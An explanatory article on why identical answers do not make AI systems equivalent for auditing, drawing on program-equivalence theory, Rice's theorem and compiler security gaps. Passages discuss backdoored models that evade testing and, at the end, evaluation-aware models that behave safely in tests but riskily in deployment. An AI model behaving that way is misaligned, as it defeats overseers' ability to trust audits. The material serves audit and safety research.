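# Output equivalence and procedural difference in AI audits

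## What does it mean for two AI systems to give the same answers?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, that judges whether the system meets some standard or whether claims about it are true. Auditors often ask the system questions and mark its answers, so two systems that give the same answers get the same marks. The systems can still differ in what they compute along the way, how much they cost to run, how they affect their surroundings and whether they always finish.

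Suppose a bookkeeper asks two AI systems, A and B, to add up the March invoices in a folder. Both correctly reply that the total is $41,830. A opened the invoices, added the amounts and stopped. B repeated the sum dozens of times, used forty times as much text as A, and, without being asked, changed the format of the due date in one invoice and saved the file. Neither the bookkeeper nor an auditor can tell A from B by reading only the replies.

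### Models, agents and audits

Both systems are built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model handles text in tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of a word, and produces its reply one token at a time. It contains a neural network, which consists of many small connected units arranged in layers. Weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections. Training determines the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they vary from request to request.

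Some models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that these steps can make a model more accurate and can indicate how it reached its answer. They describe AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight. In practice, an agent is usually a language model inside software that lets it open files, run commands or send messages. A language model without such software only returns text, but A and B are agents, which is why B could alter an invoice.

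Several other terms come from research on the inside of networks. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the input is in French. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Ablation means disabling a component to see whether and how the output changes.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, so the two are meant to give the same answers. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) gives specific phrases as an example of a trigger. A model with a backdoor triggered by a phrase may agree with a clean copy of the model on every question that lacks the phrase.

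*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit broadly: a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. How much the auditor can find out depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and alter the model's weights and activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes many degrees of grey-box access between the two, such as seeing the probabilities behind each token. It also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

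### The run record

A run record is everything that happens when a system handles one input. It has five entries:

(answer, internal states, cost, side effects, stopped or not)

Internal states include the activations and also the chain of thought, even where the provider lets the user read it. Cost can mean computation, time or money. A side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that the task did not ask for. If the run never stops, the answer entry may stay empty. The records of the two bookkeeping systems might look like this:

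| Entry | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | $41,830 | $41,830 |
| Internal states | one pass through the sum | dozens of passes through the sum |
| Cost | 3,000 tokens | 120,000 tokens |
| Side effects | none | a new version of one invoice |
| Stopped | yes | yes |

For the purpose of comparing systems, an audit is a rule that takes a run record and shows the auditor only part of it. Write *r* for the record and *O* for the rule; the auditor then receives *O*(*r*), the observation. If *O* keeps only the answer, A and B yield the same observation. If *O* keeps the answer and a log of file changes, they yield different ones. Nothing about A or B has changed between the two audits. Adding an entry to *O* can separate systems that looked alike before, and it can never make systems look alike that already looked different. (The formal theory of program equivalence rests on the same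 idea, with programs in place of AI systems.)

Two AI systems are output-equivalent over a stated set of inputs if their answer entries match for every input in the set. They differ procedurally if any other entry differs. A and B are output-equivalent on the bookkeeper's request, but they differ procedurally in their internal states, resource use and side effects.

An auditor with white-box access may still lack part of the record. Weights and activations show the model's internal states, but B overwrote the invoice on the bookkeeper's disk, and the natural place to look for that is a file log. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists system logs and records of computing use separately from model internals among the things a company may show its auditors. An auditor could have any one of these without the others.

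Answers are still the natural place for an audit to start. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. It also counts as an advantage that auditors can use black-box tests on any design, since the tests don't depend on a system's inner workings. For the same reason, these tests can't distinguish between two systems that work differently inside when their answers match.

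Some differences in internal states mean very little, though. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the activations but not the computation. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) therefore have the researcher specify which transformations, such as reordering or rotation, to disregard when comparing activations. Their survey distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns activations. If two models give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, but matching outputs do not imply matching activations.

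### Grades of sameness

"The same answers" can mean at least four things, and people who compare models often slide from one to another.

Equal accuracy is the weakest sense in which two AI systems can give the same answers. Suppose models M and N both score 88% on 100 multiple-choice questions, so each gets 12 wrong. If they miss the same 12 questions and pick the same wrong letters, they agree on all 100. If they miss entirely different questions, they disagree on 24, because exactly one of them is right on each of those questions. They can't disagree on more than 24, since each question that both miss removes two cases where only one is right and adds at most one disagreement, when their wrong answers differ. Two scores of 88% are therefore consistent with any number of disagreements from 0 to 24. Even if the models' errors were independent, exactly one model would be right on 2 × 0.88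 × 0.12, or about 21%, of questions.

In general, the share of items on which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates, as long as that sum is below 100%. Two models that both score 99% can disagree on at most 2% of the items, so high scores do limit disagreement. How much that 2% matters depends on which items it includes.

Singh (2026) explains in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers because gains and losses cancel. If a new version gets 9 items wrong that the old version got right, and 9 right that the old version got wrong, the score stays the same even though at least 18 answers have changed. Suppose the 100 items are harmful requests and the right answer is a refusal. If models M and N each refuse 88, their scores are equal, but they may fail on different requests, so a list of the 12 that get past M may be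 useless to someone who has to guard N.

Agreement on each test item is a stricter standard, and there are several terms for disagreement between models at this level. Engineers who replace one model with another call it churn, according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026). *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses "predictive multiplicity" for when competing models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same people. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) count flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. They distinguish capability metrics, which compare a model with an answer key, from distance metrics, which compare it with another model. They argue that distance metrics are better for evaluating a replacement that is supposed to behave like the original.

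Studies define a flip differently. Dutta and colleagues do not count a change from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may care less about such changes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of model compression, counts any change in the model's top option. Under the first definition, two models can have no flips and still give different answers. This is harmless in a trivia quiz, but less so if the question concerns a drug dose and one wrong answer is slightly too low while the other is ten times too high.

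Requiring equal probabilities over answers is stricter still. Suppose a question has two options, and M gives option 1 a probability of 99% while N gives it 51%. Both have the same top answer, so an item-by-item comparison counts them as agreeing. One measure of the difference it misses is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which here is 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small disturbance, such as a change of wording, is far more likely to change N's top answer to option 2 than M's.

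The remaining grade requires the same answers on every possible input. Unlike the others, it extends the set of inputs without specifying how closely the answers must match. An equivalence claim therefore has two parts, what must match and on which inputs, and it can be strict about one and lax about the other. Two models might give identical probabilities on 1,000 test questions and different ones on the next. No finite list of questions covers every prompt a user could type, and backdoors are designed to change a model's answers on prompts that testing misses.

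All four grades also depend on a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. The rule is trivial for multiple-choice questions, because the answer is one letter. With free text, somebody has to decide whether "$41,830" and "The invoices come to 41,830 dollars" count as one answer, and a different rule can change the verdict even when the models don't change.

### Sampling and distributions

Most language models can give different answers to the same question. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the system then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the system takes the most likely token. Above zero, a different pick early in a reply can change everything after it.

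For AI systems that sample their answers, output equivalence has to mean that the two systems have the same distribution of answers on each input. If an auditor required identical replies instead, a model might not count as equivalent to itself. For example, if a model answers "yes" to a question with a probability of 70% and "no" with 30%, two independent runs will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. The distribution also has to include "no answer" as a possible outcome. If the auditor discards runs that time out, the comparison will miss any difference in how often the two systems do so.

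The other entries in the run record also become distributions, and an auditor needs their values for each run. Suppose A and B each give a wrong answer in one run out of ten, and each has a very long run one time out of ten. In A the long runs are exactly the ones with wrong answers, while in B length and error are unrelated. Both systems would have the same error rate and average run length, but only in A would a long run be a sign of a wrong answer.

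A model's answers often vary between runs even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the way servers group requests from many users into batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which affects the result because computers round. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies depending on how busy the server is. A fair comparison of two systems should start by comparing one system with itself. *Sirius-Tiamat* does this by rerunning the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and row orders to see how many answers change without compression.

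### What can differ when the answers agree

Once two systems match in their answers, four kinds of difference can remain, one for each of the other entries in the run record.

Internal states matter for safety because a model can reach the right answers on a test by a method that fails on other inputs, or can contain a backdoor that no test question triggers. The computing resources and time a system uses matter because an attacker may find inputs that exhaust those resources, and because a correct answer can come too late to help the people who depend on it. Side effects, such as the deletion of a backup, can remain however good the answer was. A system that fails to stop may keep spending money or taking actions, or, if its job is to raise an alarm, may never raise it.

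## When do computer scientists call two programs equivalent?

The rule *O*, which fixes how much of a run record an auditor sees, has a counterpart in the theory of programming languages. Researchers there needed a notion of equivalence largely because of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler also rewrites code to make it faster, and its developers have to show that the new code can replace the old. Whether the replacement is valid depends on what someone can observe about a running program.

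### Contextual equivalence

Loosely speaking, two program fragments are contextually equivalent if swapping one for the other inside any complete program doesn't change the results. Pitts's *Operationally-Based Theories of Program Equivalence* turns this idea into a definition in three steps.

He begins by defining how programs run. His example is a small language with whole numbers, truth values, functions, pairs and lists. A set of rules determines what each expression evaluates to, and *M* ⇓ *n* means that the expression *M* evaluates to *n*. Some expressions run forever, so they evaluate to nothing.

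Next he defines what counts as observable. A complete program in this language can produce a whole number or a truth value, and the observer sees that result, if there is one. The observer does not see running time, memory use or intermediate steps.

The last step is to consider every program in which a fragment could appear. A context *C* is a program with a hole in it, and *C*[*M*] is the program that results from putting *M* in the hole. Fragments *M* and *N* are contextually equivalent if, for every context *C* and every result *n*,

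*C*[*M*] ⇓ *n* if and only if *C*[*N*] ⇓ *n*.

The lists [0, 1] and [0], for example, are not equivalent, because the context "take the second element of the hole" gives 1 for the longer list and no result for the shorter one. One context is enough to prove that two fragments differ, but proving them equivalent requires an argument that covers infinitely many contexts. Most of Pitts's article is about a way to avoid reasoning about all those contexts directly. He defines a relation called bisimilarity, which compares what the two fragments themselves do when evaluated or applied, and proves that in his language it coincides with contextual equivalence.

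Whether two program fragments are equivalent can depend on what an observer can see. Pitts compares an expression that loops forever with a function that loops forever once it receives an argument. If the observer sees only numbers and truth values, the two are equivalent, because the only way to get such a result from a function is to apply it, and then both loop. If the observer can also see whether an expression finishes evaluating to a function, they differ, because the function is already a finished value and the looping expression never becomes one.

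Adding features to a language has a similar effect, since it gives contexts new ways to distinguish fragments. *A Robust Graph-Based Approach to Observational Equivalence* (Ghica, Muroya and Waugh Ambridge, 2025) gives the example of a function that ignores its argument and returns 0. Applying it to 100 should be equivalent to writing 0, by what the paper describes as the fundamental equivalence of functional programming. The equivalence fails if the language includes a command that returns a given program's size in memory, which one can write using an OCaml module.

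### An observer with a clock

Linear search and binary search can both check whether a target name is on a sorted list. Linear search reads the list from the start. Binary search looks at the middle name, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats this with the rest. On a list of a million names, linear search may need a million comparisons and binary search at most 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Both always give the same answer, so an observer who sees only the answers can't tell them apart, though one with a clock easily can. Linear search is faster when the target is the first name on the list, because it finishes after one comparison while binary search needs about 20.

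Binary search and linear search can give different results if the list isn't sorted. Given the list C, A, B and the target C, binary search looks at A, moves to the right, finds only B and reports that C is missing. Linear search finds C. Under Pitts's definition, the two functions are not equivalent, because some contexts pass them unsorted lists. They are equivalent only relative to contexts that sort the list beforehand.

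Ghica and colleagues give a definition that accommodates both points. Its two parameters are the class of contexts that count and a relation that the two runs' step counts must satisfy. If all contexts count and any two step counts are acceptable, the definition reduces to ordinary contextual equivalence. If the replacement may never take more steps than the original, the definition compares efficiency as well as results. Binary search would fail that stricter test as a replacement for linear search, because linear search can take fewer steps when the list begins with the target.

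A surrounding program can sometimes detect how much work a search does without using a clock. If it supplies the function that compares two names, and the language has memory that a program can change, it can count how often the search calls that function. Whether a component's work is visible from outside therefore depends partly on how the component is connected to everything else.

Equivalent programs can differ without limit in how much computation they do. In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, Sohail and Ali (2025) give an extreme example of two functions that both return 181 whatever the input. One searches 100 million pairs of numbers for solutions to an equation and returns the largest solution, which is 181, while the other contains only the instruction to return 181.

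### Programs that do not stop

Pitts's definition treats termination as observable. If *C*[*M*] produces 5 and *C*[*N*] runs forever, then *M* and *N* are not equivalent. He also shows that the equivalence relation stays the same if the observer sees only whether a program terminates. To test whether a program produces 42, one can place it in a larger program that stops if the result is 42 and loops forever otherwise. Any difference in results therefore becomes a difference in whether some larger program stops.

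An equivalence relation must be transitive: if X is equivalent to Y, and Y to Z, then X is equivalent to Z. Leaving termination out of the definition can violate this requirement. Suppose two programs counted as equivalent whenever they gave the same answer on every input on which both stop. A program that always loops would then be equivalent to a program that returns 1 and to a program that returns 2, but those two would not be equivalent to each other. Pitts instead uses a one-way relation, in which *M* lies below *N* if any context that produces a result with *M* produces the same result with *N*. The looping expression lies below every other expression, and *M* and *N* are equivalent only if each lies below the other.

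The same issue arises when programmers compare a program with a specification instead of with another program. A program is partially correct if its answer is right whenever it stops. It is totally correct if it also stops on every input the specification covers. For example, a program can multiply *a* by *b* through repeated addition. It starts with a total of zero and, while *b* isn't zero, adds *a* to the total and subtracts 1 from *b*. It returns 12 for 3 × 4, but it never stops for 3 × (−1), because *b* starts below zero and keeps falling. The program never gives a wrong product, so it is partially correct for all integers, but it is totally correct only when *b* is zero or more.

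Partial correctness can be a very weak guarantee. A program that loops forever on every input is partially correct for any specification, because it never gives a wrong answer. An auditor who marks only the replies that arrive is testing partial correctness, and has to record the missing replies as well to learn anything about total correctness.

### Same program, same algorithm, same function

Contextual equivalence does not depend on how a program reaches its results. People also speak of two programs as using "the same algorithm", which is a stricter standard than computing the same function but a looser one than having identical code. Mergesort and quicksort both sort lists, but textbooks treat them as different algorithms. Two students can write different programs that both implement mergesort. If computer scientists could define "the same algorithm" exactly, they would have a general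 notion of procedural sameness.

In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) proposes dividing all programs into classes whose members are "essentially the same" and defining each class as an algorithm. He models this on Frege's definition of a number, in which 42 is the class of all sets with 42 members. Two programs belong to the same class if, for example, they perform two unrelated tasks in opposite orders, or if one runs a loop *n* times and the other runs it *n* − 1 times and then carries out the last round separately. Yanofsky works this out only for descriptions of primitive recursive functions, which do not include all computable functions. He concedes that the choice of which programs to group together is subjective and that different purposes call for different choices.

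Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, discuss Yanofsky's approach and argue that no equivalence relation captures the intuitive notion of sameness. They consider only sequential programs that use no randomness or outside input. This restriction strengthens their argument, because any relation suitable for a wider range of programs would also have to work for these simple ones.

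Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The usual modern version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. For 21 and 6, the remainder is 3, and since 3 divides 6 exactly, the answer is 3. Euclid subtracted instead: 21 − 6 = 15, 15 − 6 = 9, 9 − 6 = 3, and then 6 − 3 = 3, leaving both numbers equal to 3. The subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who can't yet divide could carry it out, which suggests it is a different algorithm. Yet most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the two versions disappears.

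Whether two programs count as equivalent also depends on the user's purpose. Suppose one program computes *g*(*x*), another applies *f* to a string of characters, and someone wants *f*(*g*(*x*)). They can compute *g*(*x*), store it and pass it to the second program. If both programs are fast and need little memory, the combination is also fast, but storing the intermediate string can take a lot of memory. Alternatively, they can recompute each character of *g*(*x*) whenever the second program needs it, which saves that memory but takes much more time. A programmer with a strict limit on either time or memory will regard these as different algorithms, while someone with plenty of both may consider the difference an implementation detail.

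Even one person with one purpose may not have an equivalence relation in mind, because their judgements of sameness may not be transitive. Quicksort picks one element of a list as a pivot, separates the smaller elements from the larger ones and sorts each part in the same way. A common variant uses the median of three elements as the first pivot. Changing three to five, or five to seven, hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if the number keeps growing, the program eventually takes the median of the whole list, which is practically as hard as sorting it. The first and last programs in this chain seem to use different algorithms, even though each program seems to use the same one as its neighbour. Drawing a line at some number would restore transitivity, but the line would be arbitrary.

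Blass and colleagues reject an all-purpose definition of equivalence, and Yanofsky doesn't claim to have one, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The quicksort chain is the harder problem for Yanofsky because it applies even after someone has chosen a purpose.

A more recent approach replaces equivalence with a relation that need not be symmetric. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, points out that every program that implements Euclid's subtraction version also implements the division version, since repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program can find remainders by other means. Seiller therefore orders algorithms by which programs implement them instead of sorting programs into separate classes. This matches how engineers replace components, since the new part has to meet the old part's specification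 but the old part needn't meet the new one's.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. He considers rules that turn any program into another program computing the same function, such as "add a comment at the end". The complexity *K*(*s*) of a rule *s* is the length of its shortest description. To get from program *i* to program *j*, one applies a chain of such rules, and the distance is

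*d*(*i*, *j*) = the smallest possible value of max(*K*(*s*₁), …, *K*(*sₙ*)),

where the minimum is over all chains that lead from *i* to *j*. Trivial edits thus give small distances however many of them there are, because only the most complex rule in the chain counts.

Doubrovinski requires a rule for editing programs to preserve the function of every program it is applied to. Without this requirement, simple edits might connect any two programs. One could append the code of *j* to *i* as an inactive comment, letter by letter, and then flip a switch that makes *j* active and *i* the comment. The flip isn't a valid simple rule because the two halves compute different functions in most programs with such a switch. No algorithm can check in general whether the halves agree, so a rule that flips the switch safely has to contain information about the particular programs, which makes it complex.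 Doubrovinski proves that distances between programs for the same function have no upper bound. He also proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can compute the distance or even estimate it to within a constant factor. He leaves open whether other distances would satisfy the same reasonable conditions.

This distance wouldn't help an auditor who is concerned about how much computation a program uses. "Count to a billion, then run the original program" is a short rule that preserves every program's function, so the distance between a program and its slowed-down version is small. Sohail and Ali take a more practical approach. They measure how memory use and the number of operations change as inputs grow, and check whether the outputs agree. They built a collection of 350 Python programs for three problems, including sorting and searching, and used their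 measurements to group similar implementations. This approach doesn't define sameness in general, but it makes clear which differences count. Researchers who ask whether two neural networks with the same answers run the same algorithm also have to choose which differences to count.

### Rice's theorem

Several of these results rest on limits to what any algorithm can find out about programs. The best-known general limit is Rice's theorem. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φₑ for the function that program *e* computes. Such a function is called partial because it may be undefined on some inputs, namely those on which the program runs forever. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) states the theorem as follows. Let *F* be a non-trivial set of partial recursive functions, which means a set that contains at least one function some program computes,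 but not all of them. Then the set

{ *e* : φₑ belongs to *F* }

is undecidable: no algorithm correctly tells, for every program *e*, whether its function is in *F*.

To prove this, suppose a decision algorithm *D* existed. Let *a* be a program whose function is in *F*, and *b* a program whose function isn't. A standard theorem lets us write a program *e* that runs *D* on *e*'s own code. If *D* outputs that φₑ is in *F*, *e* then behaves like *b*; if *D* outputs that it isn't, *e* behaves like *a*. Either way *D* is wrong about *e*, so *D* can't exist.

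If *F* contains just one function, such as sorting, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it sorts correctly. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. But membership of *F* depends only on inputs and results, so Rice's theorem by itself doesn't cover step counts or memory use. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which an algorithm can decide by running the program for seven steps.

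Some questions about running time are still undecidable, but they need their own proofs. Given any program Y, we can build a new program that takes a number *n* and runs Y for *n* steps. If Y hasn't finished by then, the new program stops; otherwise it counts to 2ⁿ. Its running time stays within a fixed multiple of *n*² if and only if Y never finishes. A general test for such time limits would therefore solve the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

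Undecidability means that no algorithm can correctly decide equivalence for every pair of programs. People can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent, and they can run terminating programs on a finite list of inputs and compare the outputs. A neural network of fixed size that accepts inputs up to a fixed length has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle people could compare two such networks on every input, but in practice there are far too many.

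### The correctness-security gap

Sohail and Ali illustrate superficial differences between programs with a function that checks whether three numbers satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Someone adds a line that computes the factorials of *a* and *b*, but the function never uses the result. They recommend removing such useless calculations before comparing algorithms. Compilers do much the same to save time. One of these compiler optimisations is the clearest precedent for the problem of auditing answers alone.

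In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, D'Silva, Payer and Song study rewrites that preserve everything a program computes but remove a protection its author put there. Their leading example is dead store elimination. A store is an instruction that writes a value into a variable, and it is dead if the program never reads that value afterwards. Deleting a dead store saves time and can't alter any later calculation.

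The example program handles a password in four steps:

1. It reads the password into a variable in memory.
2. It computes a hash, a scrambled version of the password that other parts of the program can use.
3. It overwrites the variable with zeros.
4. It returns the hash.

The programmer included step 3 to clear the password from memory. The compiler deletes this step as a dead store because no later instruction reads the zeros. Each password still produces the same hash as before, so anyone who tests the program's outputs will find nothing wrong. But the password now stays in memory after the function finishes, and an attacker who exploits a flaw elsewhere in the program or obtains a copy of its memory may be able to read it.

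The compiler has no bug in the usual sense. Researchers have proved dead store elimination correct by several methods, and GCC applies it by default when optimisation is on. D'Silva and colleagues explain the conflict by asking what the proofs treat as observable. They define an observation space, which specifies which states of a running program an attacker can see and what the attacker learns from each. Suppose one program sets *x* to 5 and then *y* to *x* + 1, while another sets *x* to 3 and then *y* to *x* + 3. An attacker who sees the final values of both variables can tell the programs apart, but one who sees only the final value of *y* can't, because it is 6 in both.

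Proofs of compiler correctness usually leave implicit what an observer can see. They describe an idealised machine on which a function's variables vanish when it returns, so the model has no leftover memory. On a real machine, the old contents stay in memory until something overwrites them. D'Silva and colleagues present the proof as a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer. The analyst picks a run of the optimised program, and the writer has to find a run of the original that looks the same. On the idealised machine, the writer always succeeds. If leftover memory is visible, the analyst wins by choosing a run that ends with a password still in memory, since no run of the original ends that way. Both games use the same method of proof and differ only in what can be observed.

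Timing can leak secrets in a similar way. In another of their examples, a function checks whether the first number of its input equals a certain code. If it does, the function multiplies each of three input numbers by 15, adds 3 to each product and sums the results. If it doesn't, the function performs the same calculation three times on the constant 2. The programmer wrote the second branch this way so that both branches would take about the same time. A compiler replaces the three repeated calculations with one and multiplies the result by three. The answers don't change, but the branches no longer take the same time, so an attacker with a precise clock can find out whether the number matched the code.

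Later work found both problems in widely used software. *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) examined eleven open-source security projects. Four used methods of wiping memory that may fail, and another four had a wiping function but didn't use it consistently. *Breaking Bad* (2024) tested eight cryptographic libraries for timing leaks in 44,604 experiments, compiling them for six types of processor with many versions and settings of two compilers. It found that compilers had introduced timing leaks into libraries whose programmers had tried to prevent them. It reported leaks of secret information in five of the libraries, some caused by the compilers and some by the source code itself. Language models can also reveal information through how long they take, but by different mechanisms from these ordinary programs with fixed instructions.

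### Checking for new leaks

Engineers could try to close the gap by checking each optimised program for new leaks, as they already check for wrong answers. Deng and Namjoshi, in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, prove that checking for leaks is much harder, even for dead store elimination alone. Their checker receives the original program, the optimised program and the list of stores the compiler classified as dead.

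A checker can quickly confirm that dead stores were removed correctly. It repeats the standard analysis that identifies dead stores, then verifies that the two programs are identical apart from the deletions. This takes polynomial time, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the programs' size. The result doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the checker doesn't compare two arbitrary programs. It checks known changes against a specific reason they should be harmless.

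To define leaks, Deng and Namjoshi divide a program's inputs into secret and public ones. A program leaks if two runs with the same public input and different secrets produce different outputs, or if both runs finish and leave different values in the variables that an attacker can inspect at the end. An optimisation is secure if every leak in the new program was already in the old one, for the same two secrets and public input. A leak is therefore a relation between two runs, unlike correctness, which concerns one run at a time.

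A short argument shows that no algorithm can check this in general. Take any program Y that has no input and no output, and extend it in two ways:

| Original program | After dead store elimination |
|---|---|
| run Y | run Y |
| copy the secret into variable *l* | copy the secret into variable *l* |
| set *l* to 0 | (deleted) |

If Y stops, the original ends with *l* = 0 and reveals nothing, while the optimised program ends with the secret in *l*. If Y runs forever, neither program reaches the copying step, so neither leaks. The optimisation therefore creates a new leak if and only if Y stops, so a general checker would have to solve the halting problem.

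The check becomes decidable when restricted to finite-state programs, which have a limited number of possible configurations, but it is still hard. Deng and Namjoshi prove that it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. No one knows a polynomial-time method for such problems, and most researchers expect none exists. Even when these programs have no loops, the check is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true under all assignments of its variables.

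They respond by building security into the optimisation instead of checking for leaks afterwards. Their polynomial-time algorithm deletes a dead store only if one of three conditions guarantees that the deletion is safe. The simplest is that every route from the store to the end of the program passes through another assignment to the same variable. If a program sets the password variable to 0 and then to 5, the compiler can delete the first assignment because the second will still erase the password. The other two conditions rely on taint analysis, which marks a variable as tainted if a secret could have influenced it. For instance, the compiler can delete a store if its variable is untainted both just before the store and at the end of the program.

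The drawback is that the algorithm keeps some stores it could safely delete. It also guarantees only that the optimisation adds no leak through outputs or final values of variables. The original program may already leak, and timing needs a separate analysis. Yang and colleagues also change the compiler, adding an option to keep the instructions that wipe memory.

Deng and Namjoshi extend their method of proof to several other common optimisations and find them secure. The method doesn't work for static single assignment, a transformation that modern compilers rely on heavily and that gives each assignment its own variable. If a program stores a password in *x* and later sets *x* to 0 to erase it, the transformed program stores the password in *x*₁ and sets *x*₂ to 0, which leaves the password in *x*₁.

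## What can testing answers alone establish?

In an example from D'Silva and colleagues, a compiler deletes the instruction that wipes a password from a program. The program still returns the right hash, so testing its hashes cannot reveal the deletion. A similar limit applies to audits of AI systems, whatever the auditor observes.

### The verifiability principle

An auditor can verify a property only if no two systems that look the same to that auditor differ in the property. Write *O*(*S*) for everything the auditor observes about a system *S* over the whole audit. The proof takes two lines:

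1. The verdict depends only on the observations, so if *O*(*S*) = *O*(*T*), the auditor must give *S* and *T* the same verdict.
2. If *S* has the property and *T* lacks it, that verdict is wrong about one of them.

An auditor who reads only the replies of the bookkeeper's two systems can't verify that a system leaves files unchanged. If answers are random and the observations of *S* and *T* have the same distribution, an auditor who passes *S* 95% of the time will also pass *T* 95% of the time.

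Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that verification is feasible. Two programs with identical code can't differ in whether they stop, so an auditor who sees the code meets the condition. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops.

What answers can establish also depends on which systems the auditor has to consider. If a company is certainly running one of two known models, and those models always answer some question differently, asking that question is enough to identify the model. If the company could be running anything, even a thousand questions may not be enough.

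### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 prompts to two models and finds no disagreement. If the models disagree on a share *p* of all prompts, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001.

With no disagreements among the 3,000 prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1%. A single disagreement would raise that limit to about 0.16%. For any large test with no disagreements, the limit is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts.

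A rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 disagreements in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the auditor would need to test about 30 million prompts without finding a disagreement.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the auditor wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, the models may agree on all versions of a question whenever they agree on one. In that case, the test is only as informative as 100 independent prompts, and the limit rises to about 3%.

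The limit also fails if real use differs from the test. If 2% of real prompts are in a language the test left out, the models could disagree on all of them, which would make 200,000 disagreements in ten million uses. An auditor who knows how use differs can sometimes correct for it. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the disagreement rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so the limit becomes 1%. No such correction exists for kinds of prompts missing from the test. A low average rate also doesn't protect against an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger and can put it in every prompt.

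### Models that respond to signs of a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model's behaviour varies with features that are more common in tests than in real use, such as a standard opening instruction or unusually tidy files. The model needn't have anything like the thought "this is a test".

A 2026 non-identifiability theorem applies the verifiability principle to this case. In statistics, two hypotheses are non-identifiable if they predict the same data, so no amount of data can show which is true. Here the hypotheses are about a model's alignment, roughly whether it behaves as people intend in all situations.

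The theorem defines an evaluation regime *E* as a test protocol together with the finite set of interaction histories it produces. The model's policy, π(*a* | *h*, *z*), is the probability that it takes action *a* after history *h* when it observes signs *z* that are correlated with testing. There are three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour only on the finite set of histories in *E*.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on *z*.
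- Two of these models have different alignment, behave identically throughout *E* and behave differently elsewhere.

By the theorem, no behavioural test within *E* can tell those two models apart. The probability of any history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's actions. Both models have the same action probabilities during the test, so each history has the same probability under both, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

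The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, because the conclusion follows almost immediately once two such models exist. The more important questions are whether anyone can build them and whether ordinary training produces them.

A simulation accompanying the theorem shows how large the hidden difference can be. Agents cross a ten-by-ten grid with lava and a bridge. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In use, those rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

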